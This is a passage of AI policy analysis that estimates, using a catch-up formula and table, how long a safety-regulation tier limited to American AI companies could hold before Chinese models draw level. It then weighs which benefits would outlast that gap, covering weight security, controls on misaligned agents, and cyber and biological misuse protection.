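A tier limited to American companies would slow the leaders while others kept going. How long they would stay ahead depends on the size of their lead and on how much the tier slows them. Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year, and its estimates put Chinese models 7 months behind on average, with a range of 4 to 14. If Chinese developers keep up the old pace, they draw level after:

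time = lead × 14 / (14 − American pace during the tier)

| American pace during the tier | Lead of 4 months | Lead of 7 months | Lead of 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points a year (a complete stop) | 4 months | 7 months | 14 months |
| 7 points a year | 8 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 10 points a year | 14 months | about 2 years | about 4 years |

A moderate tier lets work continue, so the lower rows fit it better than the first. With an average lead, American companies could probably keep such a tier for one to two years before Chinese models caught up. That estimate could be too short, because some developers train their models on the outputs of stronger ones (distillation) and would have less to copy if the leaders slowed down. It could also be too long, because investors and researchers might move to companies outside the tier, which would then speed up.

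Some benefits would last longer than others. Controls on misaligned agents would keep reducing the risk of an accident at American companies even after a rival caught up, because each company can cause its own accident. Better protection for model weights would stop a foreign developer from catching up by stealing them.

Protection against misuse would run out much sooner. An attacker can switch to an open-weight model as soon as one is good enough, and for cyber attacks such models trail by only four to seven months. Defenders can still use those months to repair flaws, and the repairs would keep protecting them after the tier ends. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei said that Anthropic first offered its Mythos-class models only to a limited set of partners, to concentrate on cyberdefence, and that many companies secured their systems before such models became widely available.

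The same few months would help less against biological weapons, because software companies can release a patch overnight, while vaccines and better disease surveillance take much longer to reach everyone who needs them. If open-weight models follow the leaders as closely in biology as they do in cyber attack, a tier limited to American companies would stop protecting against biological weapons long before those defences were ready.

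The Code of Practice already exempts developers from its security commitment for any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. An American tier could relax its misuse filters on the same principle, but the comparison would have to cover each danger separately, because a model that is weaker overall may still provide more information about pathogens than any model available to download.
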